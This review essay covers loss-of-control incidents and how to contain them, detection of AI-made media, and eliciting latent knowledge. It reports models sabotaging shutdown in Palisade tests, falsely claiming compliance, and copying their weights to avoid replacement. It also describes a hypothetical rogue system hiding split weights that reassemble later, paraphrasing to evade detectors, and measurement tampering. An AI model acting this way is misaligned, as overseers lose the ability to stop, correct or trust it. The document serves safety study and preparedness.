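Shutting down the internet would make it harder for a rogue system to spread and coordinate, but it would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control. The US government would need control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of them abroad, to stop traffic at the level of routing. The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, seems easier to control because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the address records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could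 use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to use other AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. He considers these tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. A hunter may need as much independence as its target to compete with it, which could create a second system that nobody controls. But the hunter's operators could give it whole data centres, while a rogue system would have to find computing power wherever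 it could.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should coordinate in advance and concentrate on prevention. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and expects them to work better when responders can identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore mostly concerns cases where responders don't know where the system is. Gruetzemacher builds on Vermeer's work and was one of its peer reviewers, so their agreement on the value of preparation is not independent confirmation.

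### Deciding when to act

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the risk. They recommend that developers set and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider requiring incident reports.

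Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a warning scale for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapting a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. Analysts would look for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradual drift from safe behaviour.

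The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of these behaviours, and at Level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. The criteria for Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures fail. The scale also has a threshold beyond which people can restore a safe state only by destructive measures.

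Below Level 5, the levels depend mostly on how often the behaviours occur and in which combinations, and much less on how hard the system is to stop. An agent that deceives its operator, takes resources and resists shutdown could put a case at Level 4 even if its operator stops it within an hour. A rare but dangerous fault in an open-weight model might rate only Level 2, although nobody could recall the model. A responder would therefore need to know both the level and how reversible the situation is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI systems can act too fast for people to intervene after detection.

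Governments have prepared unevenly. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society says the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis.

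### Whether models resist shutdown or copy themselves

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which a controlled environment was due to shut down while a model was still working on a task. The most specific figure on resistance is from the initial trials, where OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it. Some models also claimed afterwards to have complied, even as they described actions meant to prevent the shutdown.

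In experiments by Meinke and colleagues, also described by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, models including Claude Opus 3 and o1 "occasionally" copied their own weights to external servers when they believed that their developers would replace them. This is evidence of what a model will attempt under particular conditions, but not of how often self-replication would succeed, because the copy must also reach a sufficiently powerful computer, start running and keep its access.

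Like the Safety Report's evidence on copying, these results come from older models, so current systems may be able to do more. A system can also persist without copying itself. A scheduled job or a stored password may be enough to let another agent continue the work, as happened with the access material left behind in July.

### Finding every copy

Gruetzemacher explicitly leaves detection and verification out of his plan. He argues that the response should work even if both perform poorly, and that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than small ones. The second point is plausible for the start of an incident, since a collapsing power grid is hard to miss, but it helps much less at the end. His plan requires officials to keep each escalation step in place until verification confirms success, and he says that Class 2 measures need verification of extremely high confidence.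 Without it, responders cannot know when to begin or end the most damaging measures.

Gruetzemacher also describes why it may be hard to tell that a system has stopped for good. An adversarial system could split its weights across many consumer devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news. If reports suggested that containment was easing, the program would reassemble the system. He concedes that such a system might run very slowly and would have needed access to all those devices beforehand. The scenario is speculative, but restoring an ordinary backup by mistake would have much the same result.

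Even an excellent search has trouble finding every copy. Suppose a search finds each copy with probability 0.99, and finding one copy has no bearing on finding another. The chance of finding all *n* copies is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all found) = 0.99ⁿ

If a search has a 99% chance of finding each copy of the system, independently of the others, the probability that it finds every copy is about 0.37 for 100 copies and about 0.007 for 500. On average, it misses one copy out of 100, or five out of 500. To be 99% sure of finding all 100, responders would need a search that misses any given copy only about once in 10,000 times.

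The calculation assumes that each copy is found or missed independently of the others, which may well be untrue of real copies. If all 500 sit on the same kind of server under the same disguise, a search will tend to find all of them or none. In the extreme case, the chance of finding every copy rises to 0.99, but in the remaining 1% of cases the search finds none. An adversary might instead hide every copy differently. In the worst arrangement, each search of 100 copies misses exactly one, and every copy is equally likely to be missed. The chance of finding them all is then zero, even though each copy still has a 0.99 chance of being found.

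A second search helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such searches, each with a 0.99 chance of finding any given copy, would together find all 100 copies with probability 0.99. Repeating the same search may achieve little. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring software on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, the software caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. Those figures imply an overall catch rate of at least 23%. If each trial had an independent chance of catching each attack at that rate, only about three attacks would have escaped all ten trials, so the 20 that did are evidence of blind spots that repetition did not remove.

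Responders also won't usually know how many copies exist. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two separate samples, and the same method could help here. If one search finds 90 copies, another finds 80, and 72 appear in both, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. The searches have found 98 between them, so about two are probably still missing. But this estimate also assumes that the searches are independent. If some copies were hidden from both searches for the same reason, the true number would be higher. If a surviving copy can replicate, the total will also change during the search.

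### Evidence that a system is off

A system's own message that it has shut down is weak evidence, as Palisade's results suggest. A responder needs evidence that the system cannot create or alter. For the finance team's agent, this could include the mail provider's record of rejected logins, a bank statement with no new payments, and the cloud company's record that the agent's computers have stopped. For a data centre, an engineer could cut the power and check a separate meter. Tamper-evident logs would make some of this evidence harder to falsify.

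Each measurement covers only one place and one period. The bank statement cannot show whether the agent has access to an account at another bank, and finding one server off does not rule out a copy elsewhere. The team must also look for anything that could restart the agent, such as backups, scheduled jobs and credentials that still work, and for actions already under way, such as payments that the bank has accepted but not yet sent. For an open-weight model, anyone checking could confirm only that particular copies are off.

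Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until responders verify that the threat is gone. Replacing all the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, he says, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human existence. A contained system would probably stay quiet in the meantime, so officials under pressure to restore the network could not tell from its inactivity whether it was gone or only waiting.

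## How well people and detectors tell AI output from reality

Responders who want to confirm that an AI system is off can look for records that the system could not have written. Often no such record is available, and someone has to judge from content alone whether a picture, recording or report is real. People do this moderately well with some photographs and poorly with the newest videos. Detectors, programs that estimate from content alone whether AI produced it, do not reliably do better.

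Any claim that people cannot tell a fake from reality is incomplete unless it specifies who is looking, for how long and with what tools. Within days of the start of the US and Israeli war against Iran on 28 February 2026, a video of crowds looking up at a burning skyscraper in Bahrain spread widely. It was an AI fake, according to WTOP News' *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026), and it contains visible faults: two cars seem stuck together, and a man's elbow moves through a backpack. A journalist who replays the clip on a large screen can find these faults, but somebody who watches it once on a phone may miss them.

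Two rates are enough to measure how well an observer tells AI output from reality. The hit rate is the share of AI-made items that the observer calls AI-made, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the observer calls AI-made. An observer who guesses has equal rates, and so does one who calls everything fake. The gap between the rates therefore shows how well this observer can tell AI-made items from real ones under the conditions tested, from zero (not at all) to 100 percentage points (perfectly).

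These rates measure only whether people can recognise that AI made a record. The analyst in the ship case had to tell whether a record was true, which the rates don't measure.

### What a recording is worth as evidence

The philosopher Don Fallis told Northeastern University that videos let people learn about events too distant in time or space to see for themselves. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), he argues that deepfakes, which are realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers.

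Fallis uses "information" in a technical sense taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that, in this sense, a signal carries information when it changes the probability of some state of the world. An older theory by Fred Dretske required the signal to make that state certain. On Skyrms's view, information comes in degrees, so videos can carry less of it than before without becoming worthless.

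Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes whose colouring resembles that of venomous coral snakes. The more mimics there are, the less a predator learns about danger from the pattern. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the comparison in terms of two conditional probabilities: how likely a snake is to have the pattern if it is venomous, and how likely if it is not. For a recording, the corresponding comparison is a likelihood ratio:

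LR = P(recording exists | event happened) / P(recording exists | event did not happen)

After a viewer sees a recording, their odds that the event happened are their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR). Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a missile has set a US aircraft carrier on fire, and then sees a video of the fire. If a carrier were burning, the probability that a video would appear is high, say 0.9. When a convincing fake required a film studio, the probability of such a video without a fire might have been 0.001. The LR is then 900, and the video raises the viewer's estimate from 1% to about 90%. If anyone can make the video in minutes and many people have a motive to, the probability of seeing it without a fire might be 0.5. The LR is then 1.8, and the video raises the viewer's estimate only to 1.8%.

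The numbers are invented, but a fake video of a burning American carrier did circulate. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) traced it back to at least March and found it being shared again in September as fresh news. If a carrier had really burned, the same low ratio would have applied to genuine footage, because viewers could not have told it from the fakes they had reason to expect.

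Harris asks what causes this damage, and gives a counterexample to the answer that it is the number of fakes in circulation. Suppose a politician's opponents plan to fake a video of him using a slur, then cancel the plan because a genuine one surfaces. No fake exists, yet viewers who believe the genuine video could easily have been fooled. The mere ability to make fakes seems too broad an answer, because speakers have always been able to lie and people still learn from testimony. It also cannot explain why a video of a politician using a slur is more suspect than one of him uttering a platitude, since both are equally easy to fake.

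Harris concludes that the strength of footage as evidence depends on how likely relevant and convincing fakes are to exist. This matches the denominator of the ratio, which depends on motive as well as technology. Footage of a dull council meeting is still good evidence of what happened there, but footage of a military victory is much weaker evidence than it used to be. Some philosophers, including Habgood-Coote in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), think the alarm is exaggerated. Habgood-Coote emphasises the social norms that govern how people use recordings.

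### What people can detect

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites early work by Köbis and colleagues in which people recognised deepfake videos no better than chance and overestimated their own skill. But accuracy depends heavily on the generator, so results for old deepfakes are weak evidence about current ones.

People's accuracy in judging still images varies widely between studies. *What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises a study in which 50,444 people made almost 750,000 judgements of photographs, mostly of people. They correctly identified 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the authentic ones. It also cites a study of 3,002 people in several countries, who did slightly worse on images than the 50% expected from guessing. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, 161 people judged images of everyday scenes. They mistook 37%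 of the AI-made images for human work and 20% of the human-made ones for AI work.

For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real and 2,420 synthetic videos that each show one person speaking in public, such as in an official statement or a studio interview. Seven recent models generated the synthetic videos. People correctly identified 52.6% of the synthetic videos and 76.0% of the real ones.

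In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge whether 36 clips of historical scenes, films and nature were real or AI-generated. Half were real. The rest were made using three methods: generating a clip from a written description, animating a still image, and outpainting, in which AI extends footage beyond its original frame. Viewers were right 60% of the time overall, but their accuracy varied widely by method.

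| Source | What people judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *What you see is not what you get anymore* | Photographs, mostly of people | 76% | 26% | 50 points |
| *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* | Pictures of everyday scenes | 63% | 20% | 43 points |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Clips animated from a still image | 79% | 36% | 43 points |
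| Shykula and colleagues | Videos of a person speaking | 53% | 24% | 29 points |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Clips with an extended frame | 49% | 36% | 13 points |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Clips generated from text | 43% | 36% | 7 points |

Viewers judged 57% of the clips generated from text to be real, compared with 64% of the real clips. A real clip was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely as a text-generated one to be judged real, so that judgment was almost worthless as evidence. Viewers also often mistook real nature scenes for AI.

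Each method had only six clips, so one or two unusual clips could change its rate considerably. Sarfraz and colleagues also appear to have used a different generator for each method, so the differences may come more from the generators than from the methods.

The choice of material affects every such figure. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) paired videos made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney with real footage of the same subjects. It piloted 58 candidates on 100 people, then used estimates of each video's difficulty to help select the final 42. Pairing is good practice because it prevents viewers from using the subject as a clue. But such a test measures performance only on the selected videos, and nobody knows how closely these match what people ordinarily see.

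The study also found that people who were overconfident about recognising AI videos differed from others in their stated intentions to share them. This association, which the title summarises as being "sure enough to share", does not show that overconfidence causes sharing.

Laboratory viewers know that some items are fake and have a reason to look for faults. People outside the laboratory usually have neither advantage, which suggests that the figures overstate how well they detect fakes. But participants had to judge from the clip alone, while someone at home can look up who posted it and whether anyone else reported the event.

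Training helps somewhat. *What you see is not what you get anymore* also describes experiments on faces in which accuracy was 48.2% without training and 59% after participants had studied typical flaws in AI images. The benefit may not last, because developers remove these flaws. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict*, notes that hands with too many fingers, a famous clue, have largely disappeared from high-quality fakes.

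Content warnings are harder to assess. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* sets out a model in which a warning can change both how often viewers recognise fakes and how often they accept authentic videos. If a warning makes people look more carefully, the gap between the share of fakes they catch and the share of authentic videos they wrongly reject should grow. If it only makes them more suspicious, both shares rise together and people are no better at telling fakes from authentic videos. An experiment that counted only the fakes people caught would make both outcomes look like successes.

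### Detectors on new generators and altered text

On the DF26 videos, Shykula and colleagues found that state-of-the-art detectors performed close to chance. They relate the problem to changes between generations of AI models. A detector trained on the traces that older generators leave may miss the output of a new one, so a high score on an old test set is weak evidence that it will catch newer fakes. The result concerns one kind of video and one way of evaluating detectors, so other detectors may do better on other material.

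Editing can also make AI-written text harder to detect. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used other AI models to repeatedly paraphrase AI-written passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, a detector trained by OpenAI caught all of the original passages but 60% of the paraphrased ones. Human raters still gave 89% of the paraphrased passages high marks for grammar and quality.

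Detectors that need no special training did even worse. Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Paraphrasing reduced the AUROC of these detectors from 0.965 to 0.252, which means they usually rated the paraphrased AI text as more human than text written by people.

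Sadasivan and colleagues also made detectors classify human writing as AI-written. The text generators and detectors in these experiments are several years old, so the percentages do not describe current products. The experiments still show why a detector's accuracy on unedited output is a poor guide to its accuracy on edited output.

### A limit on detection

Even a perfect detector can only use differences that exist. Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a formula, using a quantity called the total variation distance, or TV. Imagine every possible rule for flagging some texts and passing the rest. TV is the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any of these rules could achieve. If AI texts and human texts have exactly the same distribution, TV is 0. If they never overlap, it is 1. The formula is:

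AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof calculates the largest possible AUROC, which is the area under a curve that plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate. When the false-alarm rate is *x*, the hit rate cannot exceed *x* + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. The highest possible curve therefore starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 when *x* reaches 1 − TV, and stays there. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2 and the area under the flat part is TV. Adding them gives the formula.

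With a TV of 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.595, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With a TV of 0.5, the maximum is 0.875. A school that wanted to catch 90% of AI-written essays while accusing only 1% of honest students would need a TV of at least 0.89, because the gap between those two rates can't exceed the TV.

The formula is sound, but predicting that detection will become impossible also requires assuming that TV shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive but acknowledge that it is hard to test, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. They offer two experiments as evidence. In one, larger models more closely matched an artificial language whose sequences were only three tokens long. In the other, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences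 of groups in GPT-2's output with those in human text. Larger versions of GPT-2 matched the human text more closely.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about modern systems. Sorting tokens into five groups discards most of what distinguishes one writer from another, so the true total variation distance (TV) could be much larger than the estimate. Companies also train chatbots to be useful rather than to reproduce the full range of human writing, so a more capable chatbot may have a more recognisable style. The assumption that more capable models write more like humans is safer when somebody trains a model to imitate a particular person or group, a case that Sadasivan and colleagues also discuss.

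Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector may have more than one text to work with. If the distributions of human and AI text differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of *n* texts from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows, so detection becomes possible again with enough samples.

For example, suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI messages and 45% of human ones. Whether the phrase appears in a single message is almost no evidence of whether an AI wrote it. But across 100 independent messages, the phrase would appear in an average of 55 from an AI account and 45 from a human account. Counting the messages that contain it would distinguish the two kinds of account with an AUROC of about 0.92, rising above 0.99 with 400 messages.

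The two results are compatible because they apply to different amounts of evidence. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, points out that the pessimistic result does not account for the number of texts or their length. An investigator may be able to collect hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, but a teacher usually has one essay, and the commanders in the ship case had one report.

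The optimistic result requires all the texts to come from the same source, so it does not apply when a person writes some of an account's posts and a chatbot writes the rest. The proof also uses an ideal detector that compares the exact probability of the texts under each distribution. Real detectors do not have access to those probabilities, especially for a generator their developers have never seen.

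Sadasivan's formula holds for any two distributions, including those of real and synthetic videos. People achieved a gap of 29 points on the DF26 videos. TV is the largest gap that any rule could achieve, so it must be at least about 0.29 for these videos, allowing for sampling error. A detector that performs near chance on the same videos is therefore missing differences that people can see. The detectors had not yet reached the mathematical limit for this material, and better ones should be possible.

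### When fakes are rare

A detector with good error rates can still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs of damage, and 100 of them are AI fakes. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine photographs, so it flags 90 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine photographs. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged photographs are fake, and the rest come from honest people who are now under suspicion.

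The general formula is the one that *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* builds on. If π is the share of fakes, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

P(fake | flagged) = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine photograph, so a flag is substantial evidence of a fake. Most flags are still wrong because only 1 in 100 of the photographs is fake. If half of the 10,000 photographs were fake, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Tests in which half the items are fake, such as that of Sarfraz and colleagues, therefore make verdicts look more trustworthy than they would be where fakes are rare.

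The detector's result is more useful to the insurer when a photograph passes. Only ten of the 9,415 photographs that the detector does not flag are fake, so passing reduces the chance of a fake from 1% to about 0.1%. An independent second check of the flagged photographs, with the same error rates, would flag 81 of the 90 fakes and about 25 of the genuine photographs. Roughly 77% of the photographs that failed both checks would then be fake. An inspector's visit would be more independent of the first check than a second detector trained on the same examples.

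People's unaided judgement is much less useful here. If the insurer's staff judged the photographs as accurately as people judged the DF26 videos, they would flag about 53 fakes and 2,376 genuine pictures, so only about 2% of the pictures they flagged would be fake. They would probably become less suspicious once they realised that most photographs were genuine, but then they would also miss more fakes.

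### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people who want to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The advantage they gain by doing so is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested for this advantage in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real scandals involving four US politicians, followed by hypothetical responses in which the politician called the story misinformation. All five experiments used written reports, and two also used video of the same scandals.

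Some of the false claims emphasised that nobody can be sure what is true any more, while others blamed political opponents and invited supporters to rally round. When the scandal was reported in writing, both kinds increased support for the politician and worked better than staying silent or apologising. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, by the same researchers, gives figures from one of the experiments. Among people who only read about the scandal, 44% said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw the claim of misinformation. Even members of the opposing party were susceptible.

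The claims mostly failed against video. The appeal to rally against opponents worked in one experiment, but Schiff and colleagues treat this as an exception. The likelihood ratio plausibly explains the result, since people who think video is hard to fake will not believe the excuse that a video is fake, whereas they know anyone can invent a written story. But the experiments were published in February 2024, before the generators in the DF26 study existed. If viewers have since learned how convincing fake video can be, they may now find the excuse more believable, though only a new experiment could establish this.

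Schiff and colleagues had expected the claims to work by reducing belief in the scandal, but the evidence for this was mixed. They also generally found no loss of trust in the media. Some participants may have accepted the claim as a reason to keep supporting a politician without believing it. In that case, proving the evidence is genuine would change fewer minds than one might hope.

### Fabricated footage in the 2026 Iran war

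*Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale, 2026), a CNN report from 10 March, listed AI-made videos about the war with Iran that showed missiles striking Tel Aviv, US special forces in captivity, and a convoy of American troops inside Iran. A publication linked to the Iranian government posted a fake satellite image of damage to a US base in Bahrain. AI fakes that experts had identified gained tens of millions of views in nearly two weeks. According to Kanchwala, the New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-generated posts over a similar period.

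People spread these videos for different reasons. Accounts associated with the Iranian government shared the video of the burning Bahrain tower, and pro-Iran accounts generally exaggerated the damage Iran's forces had done. Others apparently wanted views and the money they bring. NewsGhana's *AI Fake War Videos Flood Social Media as Iran Conflict Escalates* (2026) reports that the social media company X said it had found one operator in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts. The operator had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar the day before the first strikes. X responded by suspending payments to users who repeatedly post AI war footage without a label.

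View counts do not measure how many people believed what they saw. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that people believe the fakes and amplify them, but this is his impression rather than a measurement. The share of fakes among war footage is also unknown, so nobody can calculate how much a viewer should trust a typical clip.

Much of the misleading footage was not made with AI. A clip of a supposed explosion in Tel Aviv showed a 2015 warehouse fire in Tianjin, China. A video of Iranian military sites blowing up combined three clips that appear to be AI-generated with a real one from the previous year. On 5 October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old* (2026) identified real clips from Lebanon and Gaza alongside fake material in a video of supposed American strikes. Even a flawless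 AI detector would pass the clips from Gaza, because they are real recordings. Finding the mistake requires checking where and when the footage was shot.

Fact-checkers therefore rely heavily on evidence from outside the clip. They search for earlier copies of an image and compare buildings with pictures of the real place. The BBC also identified several fakes with Google's SynthID, which looks for a hidden watermark that some generators add to their output. For the burning carrier, Lead Stories noted that no credible news organisation had reported such an attack. The lack of reports is strong evidence against the attack, because a fire on a US carrier would leave many independent traces. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence against events inside Iran, where internet shutdowns and censorship kept witnesses from publishing what they saw. All these checks also take time, and Dale reports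 that new fakes appeared far faster than people could debunk them.

People have dismissed genuine images as AI-generated. On 28 February, US strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that later verification confirmed the photograph was authentic. It adds that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. Kanchwala reports that when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave an address to refute rumours of his death, people claimed that the address was AI-generated too.

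The people who dismissed the Minab photograph may have been lying or may have sincerely believed it was fake, and observers usually cannot tell which. Sincere mistakes happen. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Garbled lettering is a familiar flaw in AI images, but Alimardani and Rigot point out that it is also common on mass-produced textiles. Ismail spent hours defending the fact that he was real.

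Alimardani and Rigot also describe the earlier attacks on Iran in June 2025, when Israel sent evacuation notices to residents of Tehran. Some notices were vague or inaccurate, and some went out in the middle of the night during a communications blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and fake official messages circulated at the same time. Residents had to decide whether a warning was genuine before they could check it, and those who wrongly dismissed one risked staying where bombs were about to fall.

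## When an AI system reports on its own work

Residents of Tehran had to judge messages from unknown senders. The supervisor of an AI agent knows who wrote the daily report, but the author is the system being supervised. For example, the finance team's agent both pays the invoices and writes the summary that the team's control loop partly relies on. The team needs to know whether the summary is true, and a detector of AI-written text would not help with that, because everyone already knows that an AI system wrote it.

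### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study an extreme version of this problem. They imagine a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to operate. An AI system runs the machinery, and the owners watch the diamond through a camera.

The system chooses its actions in three steps. A component called the predictor uses the current footage to predict what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. A second model, trained to imitate human judgements of such videos, rates the prediction. The system searches through many sequences this way and carries out the one with the best rating.

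The owners can't follow the actions, so they judge each plan only by the video it produces. One plan stops the thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The second plan is measurement tampering, which means changing a measurement without achieving what it was supposed to measure. The owners give both plans the same rating if the videos are the same.

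The search may even rank tampering above honest plans. If the best honest plan keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time and the photograph looks right 99% of the time, the system will choose the photograph. Another million human judgements would help the second model predict more precisely which videos people like, but would give it no information about what happens out of view. More cameras and more attentive judges would make the photograph less likely to succeed, but the system would return to tampering as soon as it found a trick that fooled them all more reliably than it could guard the diamond.

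Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. They worry that sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they dislike that people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

Christiano and colleagues look instead to the predictor, which must somehow take the photograph into account to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the theft. They call such information latent knowledge, and they want to train the system to report it. If the system honestly answered "no" to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", the owners could reject the plan even if they never understood the trick.

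### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A human simulator outputs what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

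One response is to collect better training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers, and then supply the true answers. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could instead imitate a viewer thorough enough to check for every trick a person might invent. That reporter would pass the training and still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.

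AI assistants could teach the operator that physics, but the counterexample still holds if teaching takes more computation than training the predictor. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its errors, may discover useful patterns with less computation than any process of explanation that people can follow. For the same computing budget, the predictor would then still capture physics that its human operators had not learned.

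A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, is to search directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict every pixel of the video without being able to say where the diamond was.

Other proposals leave the data alone and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

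| What training penalises | Why this might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only the links between two sets of concepts. | With a large enough predictor, the links become more complicated than the human model. |
| Computing time | A simulator must reason its way to a human belief, while a translator can look up an answer. | The human reasoning may be easy in all the training cases. |
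| Reliance on late stages of the prediction | A translator can answer once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, before it has worked out the picture. | Once a thief has compromised the camera, what people will believe may be settled before the theft is. |
| Compatibility with many predictors | A translator fits one predictor's concepts, while a simulator needs only the video and works with many. | A simulator can check for one particular predictor and answer nonsense with any other. |
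| Inconsistency between similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people could spot it, which may leave a suspicious pattern. | A reporter may learn to look consistent under any check that people can apply. |

Each counterexample describes a possible case rather than a likely one, because Christiano and colleagues work on the worst case and reject a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails. They consider some counterexamples weak, especially those about computing time and consistency. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, instead tries to distinguish a safe diamond from a tampered camera by the mechanism behind the prediction.

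Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned the central difficulty into a theorem. They separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every alternative *y′*,

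P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

where P stands for the system's own beliefs. A weather system that doesn't know its wind gauge has jammed can therefore be honest and wrong.

The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not select among systems that perform perfectly in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator rather than one that is honest. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn their pattern, then every system that performs as well as possible will imitate the evaluator.

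"Impossibility" is a strong word for the first result, which rules out only a guarantee. The theorem does not establish how often training would go wrong, and real training methods favour some equally successful systems over others. The penalties in the table are attempts to control which systems are favoured. The result also covers only methods that evaluate a system by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings.

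### Stories in which the measurements stay good

The vault example involves one camera and one diamond, but Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applies a similar idea to a whole society. In its first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which causes a slow catastrophe. A hospital, for instance, can measure waiting times more easily than how well patients live after treatment. An AI system that managed the hospital to reduce waiting times might keep improving that figure long after patients had stopped benefiting.

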